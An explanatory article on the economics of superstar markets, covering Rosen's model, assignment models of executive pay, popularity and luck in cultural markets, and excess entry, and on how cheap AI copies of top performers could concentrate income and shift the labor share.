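# How costless copying of top performers could reshape labor markets under advanced AI

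## What it means to copy a top performer

In some markets, small differences in quality produce very large differences in income because the best performer can serve a large market. This is called the superstar effect, and it depends on copying. A singer who performs only in person can sell no more seats than the hall holds, while a singer who makes records can sell to anyone who can play them, at very little extra cost per listener. Economists have studied the effect mainly among entertainers and executives. AI could bring it to teaching, law, software and management, where serving more clients has usually meant hiring more people.

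In *Principles of Economics*, Alfred Marshall wrote that top incomes in several occupations were higher in his generation than ever before, and he gave two causes. General wealth had grown, so a rich client with a fortune or a reputation at stake would pay a barrister almost any fee. Better communications also let exceptionally able businessmen run undertakings over a wider area. Singers gained from the growth of wealth but hardly at all from the railway and the telegraph. Mrs Billington, a soprano, reportedly earned £10,000 in a season at the beginning of the nineteenth century. Marshall thought later singers were unlikely to improve on her earnings by nearly as much as business leaders had outdone the previous generation, so long as there was a strict limit on "the number of persons who can be reached by a human voice".

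Recording and broadcasting lifted the limit. The American economist Sherwin Rosen, who in 1981 gave the superstar effect its first formal analysis, observed that a broadcast in effect lets a performer clone a performance, since singing once takes the same effort whether a thousand people listen or ten million. TPM's *The Superstar Economy*, an extract from *The Second Machine Age* (2014) by the MIT researchers Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, borrows a comparison from the economist Alex Tabarrok to show how much market scale, the number of customers one performer can serve, has grown. Homer could tell a story to perhaps 50 people in an evening, though that figure is a guess and his earnings are unknown. Shakespeare's Globe held 3,000, and his plays could run without him there. Tolkien sold books to hundreds of thousands of readers a year or more, and since a book costs less to produce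 than a cast of actors, he could keep a larger share of the revenue. J. K. Rowling's stories sell worldwide as books, films and games, and she became the first billionaire author. At each step, the storyteller had to be present less, and each extra member of the audience cost less to reach.

### Three kinds of copy

A recording, a digital replica and an AI worker are all copies in some sense, but they behave differently in a market. A digital replica is an AI version of a particular person's voice, likeness, knowledge or way of working. An AI worker is a running instance of an AI system that does a job and isn't modeled on any one person.

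| | Recording | Digital replica | AI worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the customer gets | The same performance every time | New work in one person's manner | New work in nobody's manner in particular |
| Cost of the first copy | The performance, plus filming or taping it | Material from the person, plus adapting an AI model to it | Training a general AI system |
| Cost of the next copy | Storage and transmission | Compute for each reply | Compute for each task |
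| Can it respond? | No | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a celebrated mathematics teacher films her course. She gives each lecture once, and showing the recording to another thousand students costs almost nothing. They see exactly what she did that day. A student who gets lost can rewind, but cannot ask her why the sign changed in the third line.

Unlike a film of a teacher, a replica of her could answer questions. To build one, a developer would need an existing AI model to adapt, along with her lectures, her written explanations and perhaps years of her comments on homework. Much of the expense therefore lies in obtaining material she built up over a career and her agreement to its use. Each additional copy is another conversation, and every reply takes compute, the computer processing needed to run an AI system. A replica also carries a risk that a film doesn't, because it will get some questions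 she never faced wrong and give those answers in her name.

An AI tutor that resembles no particular teacher has by far the most expensive first copy, because somebody must train the underlying system. But the same system can also draft contracts and write software, so its developer can spread the cost over many more customers than one teacher would ever have. Dwarkesh Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like* describes the extreme case, in which companies pay only for the compute for each additional copy of a world-class engineer. Patel is only 25% sure that the essay is roughly right.

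How well the label "top performer" fits such systems depends on the work. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents new results, found by a then unreleased version of its Astra model, on ten problems that had seen no progress on the main question for at least a decade. Few living mathematicians could match that list. Models have done less well at ordinary office work. The research group Epoch AI tested leading models on jobs its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the output as it would a colleague's. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported that the best two models scored 65% on average. A few weeks later Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, and none met the standard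 for an employee. These tasks are a narrow sample because they come from one small research group, but they resemble a job more closely than an exam does.

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, rated the same Anthropic model more favorably, judging it "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer. That standard leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

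The line between a replica and an AI worker is blurry. A replica of the mathematics teacher would get much of its algebra from the underlying general model and perhaps only its tone and favorite examples from her. The more of its ability comes from the general model, the weaker her claim to what it earns.

### Marginal cost, substitutes and rent

Costless replication means that the marginal cost of copying a performance, or a performer's skill, is close to zero. Marginal cost is the cost of serving one more customer or making one more copy. Say a filmed course costs $100,000 to make and ten cents for each student who watches it. With a thousand students the cost per student is $100.10, and with a million it is 20 cents. The cost per student of classroom teaching doesn't fall this way, because every thirty students or so need another teacher.

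Low marginal cost matters less when customers can make up for lower quality by buying more. Brynjolfsson and McAfee describe a bricklayer who lays a thousand bricks a day and another who lays nine hundred. A builder who cannot get the faster one can hire the slower one for a little longer, so pay follows output. Mapping software is different, because ten mediocre maps do not add up to one good map. Economists call sellers imperfect substitutes when one seller's work cannot fully replace another's, so that more of the second best does not make up for the best. When sellers are imperfect substitutes and marginal cost is near zero, the result can be a winner-take-all market, in which reward depends on rank and those at the top receive most of it.

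Much of what the winner receives is rent, which economists define as any income above what is needed to keep a person or asset in its present use. If a singer earns $1 million a year but would go on singing for anything over $80,000, because that is what her best alternative job pays, then $920,000 of her income is rent. People fight over rent because it can pass from the singer to a record company, the tax authorities or her listeners without her singing any less.

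Copying can create rent by widening the market of whoever controls the copies, but it can also destroy rent. Marshall, writing about ships and blast furnaces, held that things people can multiply without limit do not keep a scarcity value for long, and he expected much the same of some skills. Copying clerks, who wrote out documents by hand, had once earned more than almost any manual worker because few people could write. Marshall expected the trade to rank as unskilled once everybody could. A hit song keeps its scarcity value because copyright lets one owner decide who may copy it. Clerks had no such protection, and a lawyer whose ordinary skills turn up in several competing AI systems may be closer to the clerk's position than to the singer's.

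Two measures help track where the money goes. The top share is the part of all income, sales or plays that goes to the top 1%, or another stated fraction. If the ten best-paid of a thousand singers earn $60 of every $100 paid to singers, the top 1% share is 60%. The labor share is the part of national income paid for work, rather than as profits or returns on property.

The top share and the labor share can move separately. A singer who signs a huge contract raises the top share, but her money still counts as pay. A company that replaces a thousand middling clerks with AI workers may leave the ranking among its remaining employees much as it was and yet lower the labor share, because wages become profit. Marshall had already considered both. He thought the share of income going to the very rich in England had perhaps not grown, but suspected that in America income from property was gaining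 on income from labor and that the income of the very rich was rising fastest.

### Why "costless" is an approximation

"Costless" is almost literally true of a digital recording, but less true of an AI copy, because the copy uses compute every time it does anything.

In October 2025, Epoch AI roughly estimated that a software engineer who spends an hour debugging a program costs an employer perhaps $50 to $100. GPT-5, then a leading OpenAI model, typically needed between 100,000 and a million tokens (the word fragments AI companies use to measure usage) for a task of that size, which comes to $1 to $10 at $10 per million tokens. The copy thus cost between a hundredth and a fifth as much as the person, but still a good deal more than playing a song to one more listener.

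Chips also limit how many copies can run at once. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 was producing about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens, so that output would match about 80 million workers. On software tasks, however, GPT-5 used between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do what a person does in a day, which implies only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two methods, Epoch AI estimated about 7 million AI workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to around 300 million. That range is too wide to pin down the size of the workforce, and the estimate covers only tasks that AI could do at the time, but the middle figure is well under 1% of the world's working population.

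The computing capacity available to run copies is growing fast, but it is expensive. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of the group's findings, the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

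Some employers have found that cheap copies can add up to a large bill. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chip maker Nvidia, said that for his team "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees" (Landymore, 2026, *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents*). His deep-learning team is not a typical office, but the remark is consistent with Epoch AI's figure of $1 to $10 an hour, since an engineer may run several agents at once and give them work that no one would have paid a person to do.

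The price of any given level of performance drops steeply over time. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one estimate that token prices, at constant performance on standard tests, may be falling by a factor of between 10 and 1,000 a year, depending on the level. It also cites work by Erol and colleagues in which the cost of solving test problems fell about 24-fold a year on one set of mathematics questions and only about threefold on another. It is less clear whether an hour of work from the very best systems is getting cheaper. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord pointed out that the familiar charts of AI progress leave out what the work costs, and argued that hourly costs at the frontier may be climbing, though others dispute that reading. Copying last year's best AI worker is thus closer to costless than copying this year's, which is the one customers want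 in a winner-take-all market.

The price of a successful piece of work also has to cover the failed attempts. OpenAI published the token cost of finding its ten mathematical results. But eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* noted that the company had also tried other major problems without success, and did not disclose how many or what those attempts cost.

Compute is therefore a scarce complement, meaning an input that copied work still needs and that cannot easily be copied. People can be scarce complements too. A copied lawyer may still need a person with the right to appear in court, and a copied teacher may need an adult in the room who can keep order.

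### From a cheap copy to politics

Cheap copying first increases the number of customers a top performer can reach, since one performer can now serve people who used to need hundreds. The effect on incomes then depends largely on how customers choose that performer, and on whether they judge quality for themselves or follow what others have already chosen. It also depends on competition, because a lone seller of the best copy can charge far more than it costs to make another, while several sellers of near-identical copies will push the price down toward the cost of compute and leave most of the gain with their customers. Whatever remains above cost goes to the owner of the copy, who may be the performer, a record company, an employer or an AI developer. Who owns the copy determines whether the money is pay or profit, and so whether it affects the share of income going to top earners, the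 share going to labor, or both. These changes in income also affect politics, because people who lose a livelihood and people who acquire a fortune both have reason to press their governments, though the newly rich have more money to spend on doing so.

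## How a larger market turns small differences in quality into large differences in pay

Rosen's 1981 paper, *The Economics of Superstars*, derived the superstar effect from two conditions. Sellers must be imperfect substitutes, and many customers must be able to use one performance at the same time, with each additional customer adding little cost (joint consumption at low marginal cost). Rosen explained both conditions to general readers in *The American Scholar* in 1983.

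Imperfect substitution lets a better performer charge more, and joint consumption lets her sell to many people at once. Surgery, one of Rosen's examples, meets only the first condition. If one surgeon saves 10% more lives than another, patients will pay more than 10% extra for her. But she operates on one patient at a time, which limits how much she can earn.

Whether a market needs both features is debatable. In his 1983 essay, Rosen claimed only that at least one of them would be present wherever superstars appear. Perri (2012), in *A Competitive Model of (Super)Stars*, went further, arguing that markets without these features can also have superstar effects, and that small differences in quality need not lead to large differences in earnings.

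### From quality to price to income

In Rosen's 1981 model, a performer of quality *z* can charge a price of

*p* = *vz* − *s*

where *s* is the cost of the buyer's time and *v* is what buyers pay, time included, for each unit of quality. The market sets *v*. If one singer offered more quality for the same total cost, listeners would move to her until prices adjusted.

Price rises faster than quality because a listener gives up the same amount of time however good the singer is. Suppose a listener values the evening at $20 and each unit of quality, *v*, at 30 cents. A singer of quality 100 gives $30 worth of music and can charge $10 for a ticket. A singer of quality 101 can charge $10.30, so 1% more quality brings a 3% higher price. Below a quality of about 67, the music is worth less than the evening, and nobody would come even if the ticket were free. Going to more concerts doesn't make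 up for lower quality here, because a listener who goes to two weaker concerts gives up two evenings.

Income rises faster still, because a singer who can charge more also finds it worth reaching more people. How many more depends on what it costs to reach them. Suppose a singer who is 10% better than her rival can charge 30% more. If doubling the audience quadruples a singer's costs, she sings to 30% more people and earns 69% more. If doubling the audience multiplies costs by only about 2.4, she reaches nearly three times the rival's audience and earns 3.7 times as much.

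In Rosen's model, one more unit of quality adds *v* times the size of the audience to a performer's income. Better performers have larger audiences, so each improvement is worth more to them than to less talented performers, and income rises at an increasing rate with quality. When copying is costless, almost nothing but the size of the market limits the audience. In that case, Rosen observed, a less talented performer who charges the same price as a better one loses all the business, and the better one can charge slightly more without losing many customers.

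Quality is hard to measure in most of these markets, but sport allows a rough comparison with pay. In Rosen's day, the top five money winners in professional golf earned four or five times as much as the players ranked fiftieth or sixtieth, though they took less than 5% fewer strokes.

### Matching the best singer to the largest hall

In Rosen's model, performers choose how many people to reach. Other models take venues of different sizes as given and determine who performs in each. Autor's MIT lecture slides, *Superstars and Mediocrities* (2026), trace this approach to Jan Tinbergen in the 1950s and Michael Sattinger in the 1970s. Sattinger asked how earnings could be far more unequal than ability in an ordinary competitive market. Part of the answer was that workers are indivisible. A company cannot combine several weak chief executives into one strong one, so it has to assign one person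 to the job, and that person's earnings depend on the job as well as on ability.

Terviö (2008), in *The Difference That CEOs Make*, and Gabaix and Landier, in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*, applied this idea to executives. In the basic model, output equals the performer's quality multiplied by the size of the venue.

Suppose three singers give performances worth $1.00, $1.01 and $1.02 to each listener, and three halls have 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 seats. Each hall's owner hires a different singer. An extra cent of quality is worth $10 a night in the smallest hall and $1,000 in the largest. The owner of the largest hall will therefore outbid the others for the best singer, and the owner of the middle hall will outbid the owner of the smallest for the second best.

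Suppose the lowest singer earns $500. The middle hall takes in $10,100 with the middle singer and would take in $10,000 with the lowest, so its owner will pay the middle singer up to $600. The largest hall takes in $1,000 more with the best singer than with the middle one, so its owner will pay the best singer up to $1,600.

| Singer | Worth per seat | Seats | Takings | Highest pay | Left for the hall |
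|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | $1.00 | 1,000 | $1,000 | $500 | $500 |
| Middle | $1.01 | 10,000 | $10,100 | $600 | $9,500 |
| Best | $1.02 | 100,000 | $102,000 | $1,600 | $100,400 |

The best singer is 2% better than the worst and can earn 3.2 times as much. Most of the money still goes to the owners of the large halls, who hold the scarcer asset.

These are upper limits because with only three singers there is room to bargain. The middle singer might get as little as $510, which is what the smallest hall would pay to have her instead of the lowest singer. With thousands of singers and halls, each singer has a near-equal just below her, and there is almost nothing left to bargain over. Pay then follows the formula

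*w*′(*i*) = *Y*ₐ(*i*) · *a*′(*i*)

Here *i* is a singer's rank, counted from the bottom, and *w*′(*i*) and *a*′(*i*) are how much pay and quality rise with one small step up in rank. *Y*ₐ(*i*) is how much an extra unit of quality adds to takings in that singer's hall. In the example, it equals the number of seats. A singer's pay is the lowest singer's pay plus the increases at each step up to that singer's rank. For the best singer, that is $500, plus one cent times 10,000 seats, plus one cent times 100,000 seats.

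A singer's pay therefore depends only on the singers and halls at or below her own rank, and it can rise without anyone singing better. If the largest hall grew to a million seats, the best singer could earn $10,600 and the other two would get nothing extra. If the middle hall doubled in size, the middle and best singers could each earn $100 more.

Terviö also showed that this pay matches what a performer contributes, if we count the effect on everyone else. If the best singer became worth only $1.00 a seat, the middle singer would move to the largest hall and the two $1.00 singers would perform in the others. Total takings would fall from $113,100 to $112,000. That $1,100 loss equals the gap between the best singer's pay and the lowest singer's.

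Gabaix and Landier estimated how much better the top chief executives of large American companies would have to be to explain what they earn. The differences were tiny. If a company replaced the 250th-ranked chief executive with the best one, its value would rise by 0.016%, or $8 million for a company worth $50 billion. Yet the best chief executive earns over 500% more than the 250th.

In the model, pay in any one year rises roughly with the cube root of company size, so a company eight times as large as another pays its chief executive about twice as much. But if all large companies grow sixfold, pay also rises sixfold, because every company has more to gain from a slightly better chief executive and they all bid for the same few people. Between 1980 and 2003, the pay of American chief executives and the stock market value of large companies both rose about sixfold.

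### What happens when scale gets cheaper

Koenig (2021), in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, used the assignment model to study how a technology like television affects pay. In the model, theaters of different sizes each hire one entertainer, and television lowers the parameter that sets how quickly costs rise with the size of a production.

In Koenig's version, the share of entertainers who earn more than a given amount falls as a power of that amount. If the power is 3, incomes above $1 million are a thousandth as common as incomes above $100,000. If cheaper access to large audiences lowers the power to 2, they are a hundredth as common. This gives the first two of Koenig's four predictions: the number of people with extremely high incomes grows, and this growth is greatest at the very top and shrinks quickly below it, so the income gap between the best-paid 1% and the rest of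 the best-paid 10% widens.

The other two predictions, about everyone else, are that there are fewer jobs at middling pay and that some performers leave the profession. Rosen's price equation helps explain why. When stars reach more people, the supply of good entertainment grows and the price of a unit of quality, *v*, drops. Suppose it falls from 30 cents to 25. The singer of quality 100, who charged $10, can now charge only $5, and a singer of quality 80, who used to charge $4, can charge nothing. A singer of quality 110 must cut her price from $13 to $7.50, but she comes out ahead if her audience more than doubles. How many of the losers stay on at low pay and how many quit depends on what they could earn elsewhere. Koenig found this pattern among American entertainers when local television stations opened.

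These predictions set the superstar model apart from the more common account, in which technology raises the productivity of skilled workers. That account usually divides workers into a few groups and treats the workers in each group as interchangeable, so it cannot easily explain why pay would grow faster for the top 0.1% than for the rest of the top 1%. It also has trouble explaining why some workers' real pay falls.

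### One singer in every hall

All these assignment models assume one performer per venue. Television let each venue reach a larger audience, but a performer could still appear at only one venue at a time. Recordings and AI copies remove that limit because they can be used in many places at once.

If the best of the three singers can perform in two halls at once, she takes the two largest. The middle singer moves down to the smallest hall, where she is worth only $10 more than the lowest singer and can earn at most $510. The lowest singer has no hall. If the best singer can perform in all three, neither of the others has a hall, and each earns her outside pay, meaning what she could earn in another job.

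Listeners gain very little. When the best singer performs everywhere, total takings rise from $113,100 to $113,220, or about a tenth of one percent, plus whatever the other two singers produce in their new jobs. If any singer could make $500 outside music, the middle singer loses $100 a night, and the lowest earns the same but has to leave music. Both lose more if other work pays less, or if many displaced performers look for it at once. The best singer's share of the $113,220 depends on whether copies of the runner-up are also for sale.

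Gabaix and Landier assumed that a manager can improve only one company at a time and noted that this leaves companies no incentive to merge. If a company could copy its best manager, it would have a reason to buy its competitors and have copies of that manager run them all.

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) simulates a labor market in which AI agents compete for posted jobs. One test raised the number of jobs an agent could hold at once from one to eight. Winner-take-all outcomes were strongest when agents could take many jobs at once and the jobs were similar. When jobs were more varied, work spread among more agents. The simulation is simplified and leaves out bargaining, for example, so its results suggest a direction but are not a forecast for human workers. The finding about varied jobs also shows a limit of the three-hall example, which assumes that every audience ranks the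 singers in the same order. If the small hall wanted folk songs and the large one opera, the lowest-ranked singer might keep her job even if copying were free.

### Work that fails the conditions

Many jobs lack at least one of Rosen's conditions. A skilled dentist can work across three chairs by using assistants and having patients wait, but the length of the day still limits how many people one dentist can treat. Plumbers and nurses face the same limit. Rosen asked readers to imagine how few dentists there would be if one could treat a thousand patients at once. A salesman on commission earns roughly in proportion to what he sells, and a firm that wants to sell more can hire more salesmen. In routine work, nearly any competent person gets the same result, so there is no difference in quality for a larger market to magnify.

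Differences in pay within occupations fit this pattern fairly well. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) compared 90th-percentile earnings with median earnings in several American occupations. Actors at the 90th percentile earned 4.2 times the median for their occupation, and truck drivers 1.4 times. Unlike truck drivers, actors can reach a large market with the same work, though the two jobs surely differ in other ways too.

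AI would change some of these cases more than others, because a system that gives dental advice can serve a thousand patients at once, while one that drills teeth needs a machine in every surgery. Copying routine work lowers its price without creating a star performer.

AI researchers appear to meet both conditions. A handful of models serve nearly a billion ChatGPT users, so one person's improvement can reach all of them. Hiring more researchers also doesn't easily make up for weaker judgment, because compute limits how many experiments a laboratory can run. In Epoch AI's illustration, a laboratory can run ten large experiments at a time. A very good researcher would learn something from two of them and a star from three, and hiring more very good researchers would mostly yield the same two results. The best-paid researchers earn more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues, but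 Rosen's mechanism can produce such a gap from a small difference in ability, so pay is a poor guide to how much better they are. An AI copy of the most expensive researcher might therefore speed up research much less than one would expect from the salary.

### Executive pay and power over boards

The assignment model treats a chief executive's pay as the result of companies bidding against one another. Bebchuk and Fried (2003), in *Executive Compensation as an Agency Problem*, rejected that premise for public companies whose shares are spread among many owners. They argued that boards do not bargain at arm's length with managers, who can influence their own pay, so pay meant to align managers with shareholders becomes part of the agency problem. On this view high pay is still rent, but it comes from the executive's power over the board and has little to do with market size or scarce talent.

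Gabaix and Landier replied that, taken literally, this would mean the average American chief executive "steals" about 80% of his pay, which they found implausible. That answers only the most extreme version of the argument. They accepted that such forces had almost certainly been at work, particularly in the most extreme pay packages. In their own model, if a few badly governed companies overpay, the others have to raise their offers to keep their executives, and pay can rise by a large amount everywhere.

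The data on pay and company size support the market view for some periods. Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat, in *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, tested the model on years the original study had not covered. Between 2007 and 2009, average company value fell by 17% and chief executives' pay by 28%, and from 2009 to 2011 value rose by 19% and pay by 22%. But Autor points out that pay tracked stock market value closely from 1970 to 2004 and not over the longer run. *Does the Market for CEO Talent Explain Controversial CEO Pay Practices?* found that competition for talent helps explain why companies set pay by comparison with their peers and reward executives for luck, but no evidence that it explains the overall rise in pay.

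Autor also uses the figures against another rival theory, that companies design pay mainly as an incentive. Large companies are harder to monitor, so if this were true, their executives' pay would depend more on performance, but it depends less. This is a good argument against the incentive theory but not against Bebchuk and Fried, since an executive with power over the board would be happy with a weak link to performance.

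A bigger problem for the bidding story is that companies seldom hire chief executives from one another. Cziraki and Jenter (2022), in *The Market for CEOs*, found that more than 80% of new chief executives were current or former employees or board members of the company that appointed them, and that companies hired away another firm's chief executive in only 3% of cases. An executive who knows one company very well may be worth much less elsewhere. If so, what the company must pay depends little on the next-best person in the national ranking. But Gompers, Kaplan and Mukharlyamov, in a paper also titled *The Market for CEOs*, found that over 75% of new chief executives came from outside at companies that private equity firms had acquired in large buyouts. Perhaps owners with a large stake search harder than a board does, or perhaps they buy companies that need a change.

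In *Difference That CEOs Make* (2007), a set of slides on the assignment model, Terviö called it an open question how much of executive pay comes from competition and how much from market failure. Chief executives are therefore an uncertain guide to what cheap copying would do. Entertainers are a better guide, because a singer has no board to influence and the audience can stop buying tickets.

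## Quality, popularity and luck in choosing the winner

Audiences can stop buying tickets, but they may not have picked the best singer to begin with. Rosen's model and the assignment models assume that buyers can tell who is better. If buyers instead choose what they already know or what other people have chosen, cheap copying may spread the work of someone who was merely lucky early on.

### Stars among equals

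The economist Moshe Adler argued in 1985 that stars can arise among performers of equal talent. In his account, people enjoy an artist's work more as they learn more about the artist. They learn by listening, reading about the artist and talking to friends, and it is easier to find articles about a popular artist or friends with an opinion. Listeners therefore have good reason to choose whoever others have chosen. Adler's 2005 handbook chapter, also titled *Stardom and Talent*, compares this account with Rosen's.

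Suppose two singers, Anna and Bea, are equally good. A listener with ten friends values either singer's music at $5, plus $1 for each friend who follows that singer. If six friends follow Anna and four follow Bea, Anna's music is worth $11 to the listener and Bea's $9, so the listener chooses Anna. Other people choose the same way, and once all ten friends follow Anna, her music is worth $15 to the listener and Bea's only $5.

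Adler thought pure chance could produce the first small lead, though artists may try to create one themselves. An author can buy copies of her own book to get it onto the bestseller list, and a musician can pay a disc jockey to play his records. A lead also affects how people judge talent. They compare a singer they know well with one they have hardly heard, and conclude that the unfamiliar one isn't as good.

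Rosen and Adler disagree about what happens to a star with equally talented rivals. In Rosen's model, equally talented singers who sell recordings undercut one another until the star earns no more than she could in another job. In Adler's, the star, Anna, keeps her listeners as long as she charges less than $10, even if her rival Bea gives her music away, because anyone who switched alone would have nobody to talk to about Bea's music.

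Adler retells an example by the economists Lex Borghans and Loek Groot, who doubted that talent and copying were enough to make a star rich. Two listeners each value the better singer at $2 and the other at $1. Without copying, each singer serves one listener, and the better one earns $2. With free copying, the weaker singer could sell to both listeners for pennies, so the better one can't charge more than $1. She now has two customers and still earns $2. Borghans and Groot concluded that people must also want to watch whoever is known to be the best. Adler replied that the weaker singer's lower price already makes up for her lower talent, so people must want popularity. But the better singer's earnings depend on the size of the audience. With a thousand listeners and the same two singers, she would earn $1,000 from the difference in talent alone.

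### Talent that shows over time

*The Economics of Rising Stars* (MacDonald, 1988) models audiences who learn which performers are talented by watching them. Every performer gives some good performances and some bad ones, but talented performers give good ones more often.

Say half of all newcomers perform well 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. Nobody can tell them apart at first, so the chance that a newcomer gives a good show is 60%. After one good show, the chance that the next is good rises to 75%, and after two it is 84%. If the first show is bad, the chance that the next is good drops to about 38%. Performers with a good record can therefore charge more and fill larger halls, and those who start badly give up.

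MacDonald concluded that people enter such an occupation only when young and stay only if they succeed. Beginners accept much lower earnings than they could make elsewhere because success, though rare, pays very well.

Luck matters here too, but less as the record grows. In the example, 30% of the weaker performers get through their first show, but only 9% get through two. The market is worse at correcting the opposite mistake, because one in ten of the stronger performers has a bad first show, and if they quit, nobody learns what they could do.

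### The same market, eight times over

Sales figures alone can't settle which account is right. Adler cites work by Kee Chung and Raymond Cox, who found that artists' success follows the pattern one would expect if each sale made the next more likely. Günther Schulze objected that choices based on talent could produce the same pattern. The Queen Elizabeth piano competition offers better evidence because its organizers set the playing order at random. Victor Ginsburgh and Jan van Ours found that the order affects the results and that pianists who do well there have more success afterward, so luck in the draw affects some careers. But concertgoers may follow the prizewinner because they trust the jury, rather than because they want to hear what everyone else is hearing.

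*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) got around the problem by running the same market several times. Its website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 participants, most of them young Americans, who could play and rate the songs and download them for free.

The researchers randomly assigned a fifth of the participants to an independent group, who saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest went into eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero. The researchers ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people in each world and 1,400 in the independent group. They used the independent group's downloads to measure quality, since nobody in that group knew what others had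 chosen.

In the first experiment, the songs appeared in random order. In the second, each world's list ran from the most downloaded song to the least. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, reported that with the songs in random order, participants who saw the download counts had about a 20% chance of playing the most popular song and a 7% chance of playing one of average popularity. With the sorted list, the chances were almost 50% and about 5%.

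Download counts made success more unequal in all eight worlds of both experiments. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song has the same share of downloads and close to 1 if one song has them all, ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 in the worlds with songs in random order and from 0.45 to 0.56 in those with sorted lists. It was 0.19 in the second experiment's independent group.

The counts also made success harder to predict. A song's market share differed more between worlds than between two random halves of the independent group. The sorted list raised this unpredictability by about half, although the increase narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

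Salganik and colleagues found that quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The market shares of the best songs varied most from world to world. A song needed some appeal to become a hit, but several songs had enough, and a different one could come out on top in each world.

A third experiment, with 2,930 people who were older and more international, produced about as much inequality as the second but less unpredictability. These participants each played about twice as many songs, and Salganik and Watts suspected that good songs were therefore less likely to go unnoticed. Taste also affected the rankings. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, finished in the bottom half in six of the second experiment's eight worlds but came fifth and sixth in the two worlds of the third.

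*Leading the Herd Astray* tested whether a false lead can last. In an experiment with 12,207 participants, the researchers inverted a popularity ranking of songs and showed it to participants. False popularity became real for most songs, but the market as a whole did not stay inverted.

These experiments show that early luck can decide which good songs succeed. They are weaker evidence for Adler's explanation, that listeners follow the crowd to have something to talk about, because participants couldn't share opinions on the site. Participants may have taken a high count as a sign of quality, or just clicked on whatever was at the top. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be much stronger in real markets, where advertising and critics add to it. Real markets also have prices, which the website did not.

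### Too many contestants

The economists Robert Frank and Philip Cook argued in *The Winner-Take-All Society* (1995) that the large prizes in winner-take-all markets attract too many people. Frank explained in *The American Prospect* that the fastest runner in a school of 1,001 students is barely faster, on average, than the fastest in a school of 1,000, so one more contestant adds almost nothing to the winner's performance. But the newcomer considers her own chance of winning and ignores that she lowers everyone else's. Frank compared this to pollution, where people also ignore the harm they do to others.

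Suppose each singer's best song turns out to be worth anything from nothing to $1 million to the public, with every value equally likely. Only the most valuable song of all sells, and its singer collects its full value. Anyone who doesn't try to become a singer earns $50,000 in another job.

| Singers who enter | Average value of the best song | Each singer's average income | What the last entrant adds |
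|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | $667,000 | $333,000 | $167,000 |
| 4 | $800,000 | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| 10 | $909,000 | $91,000 | $9,000 |
| 19 | $950,000 | $50,000 | $2,600 |

The country does best with four singers, because the fifth would add less than the $50,000 she could produce elsewhere. But singing pays better than other work until there are 19 singers. The 15 extra singers raise the value of the best song by $150,000, but they would have produced $750,000 in other work.

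People may enter winner-take-all markets even when the odds don't justify it. In experiments reported in *Explaining Excess Entry in Winner-Take-All Markets*, winner-take-all games attracted substantially more entrants than games with the same expected payoff but a less extreme spread of prizes. The researchers found no support for the idea that people simply enjoy winning or think they control the outcome. Their explanation draws on cumulative prospect theory, in which people give too much weight to small chances of large gains.

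Frank's remedy was a higher tax on top incomes, which he thought might even raise economic growth by steering people into more useful work. Rosen, reviewing the book in 1996, doubted that the problem was large, because people with poor odds learn this quickly and leave.

Another reply is that the losers help a market find its winners. In comments under The Big Questions' *Arsenic and Gold Medals* (2010), the economist Steven Landsburg pointed out that the failure of tens of thousands of restaurants isn't wasteful, because it helps to sort out the best. He still thought there were too many athletes, because new customers need new restaurants while a fixed number of athletes can entertain the whole world. In his example, a race between two runners is worth $5.9 million and a race between three is worth $6 million, so the third runner adds $100,000 but expects to win $2 million. A reader answered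 that the two-runner race could just as well be worth $3 million, in which case the third runner would add more than he expects to receive. The reader was thinking of variety, because people watch the Olympics partly to see athletes from obscure countries compete against the giants.

The table counts the value of discovering a better singer, but not the value of variety. Where tastes differ, a newcomer can be valuable without being the best at anything. There may also be more undiscovered talent than the table implies. Autor asks how much of the scarcity of talent is intrinsic and how much comes from failing to discover it.

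A larger market makes it worthwhile to try more candidates, but the number who enter grows even faster. If copying made the best song worth up to $100 million instead of $1 million, the ideal number of singers in the example would rise from 4 to 44, while the number who enter would rise from 19 to 1,999.

All this assumes that the winner collects the full value of her song. If listeners could get the runner-up's song for free, the winner could charge only for the difference between the two, as in Borghans and Groot's example. Each entrant would then expect to earn exactly the value she adds, and entry would stop at four, or at 44 in the larger market. Competition from the runner-up therefore keeps prices down and discourages excess entry. If Adler is right, that competition is weak, because the runner-up's song is a poor substitute when nobody else is listening to it.

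### When copying is free

If buyers can judge quality for themselves, a winner who isn't the best doesn't stay on top for long. A slightly better newcomer can offer copies to everyone at once, and the leader has no loyal following to protect her position. Stars would be replaced often, and each would earn only as much as her lead over the next best was worth.

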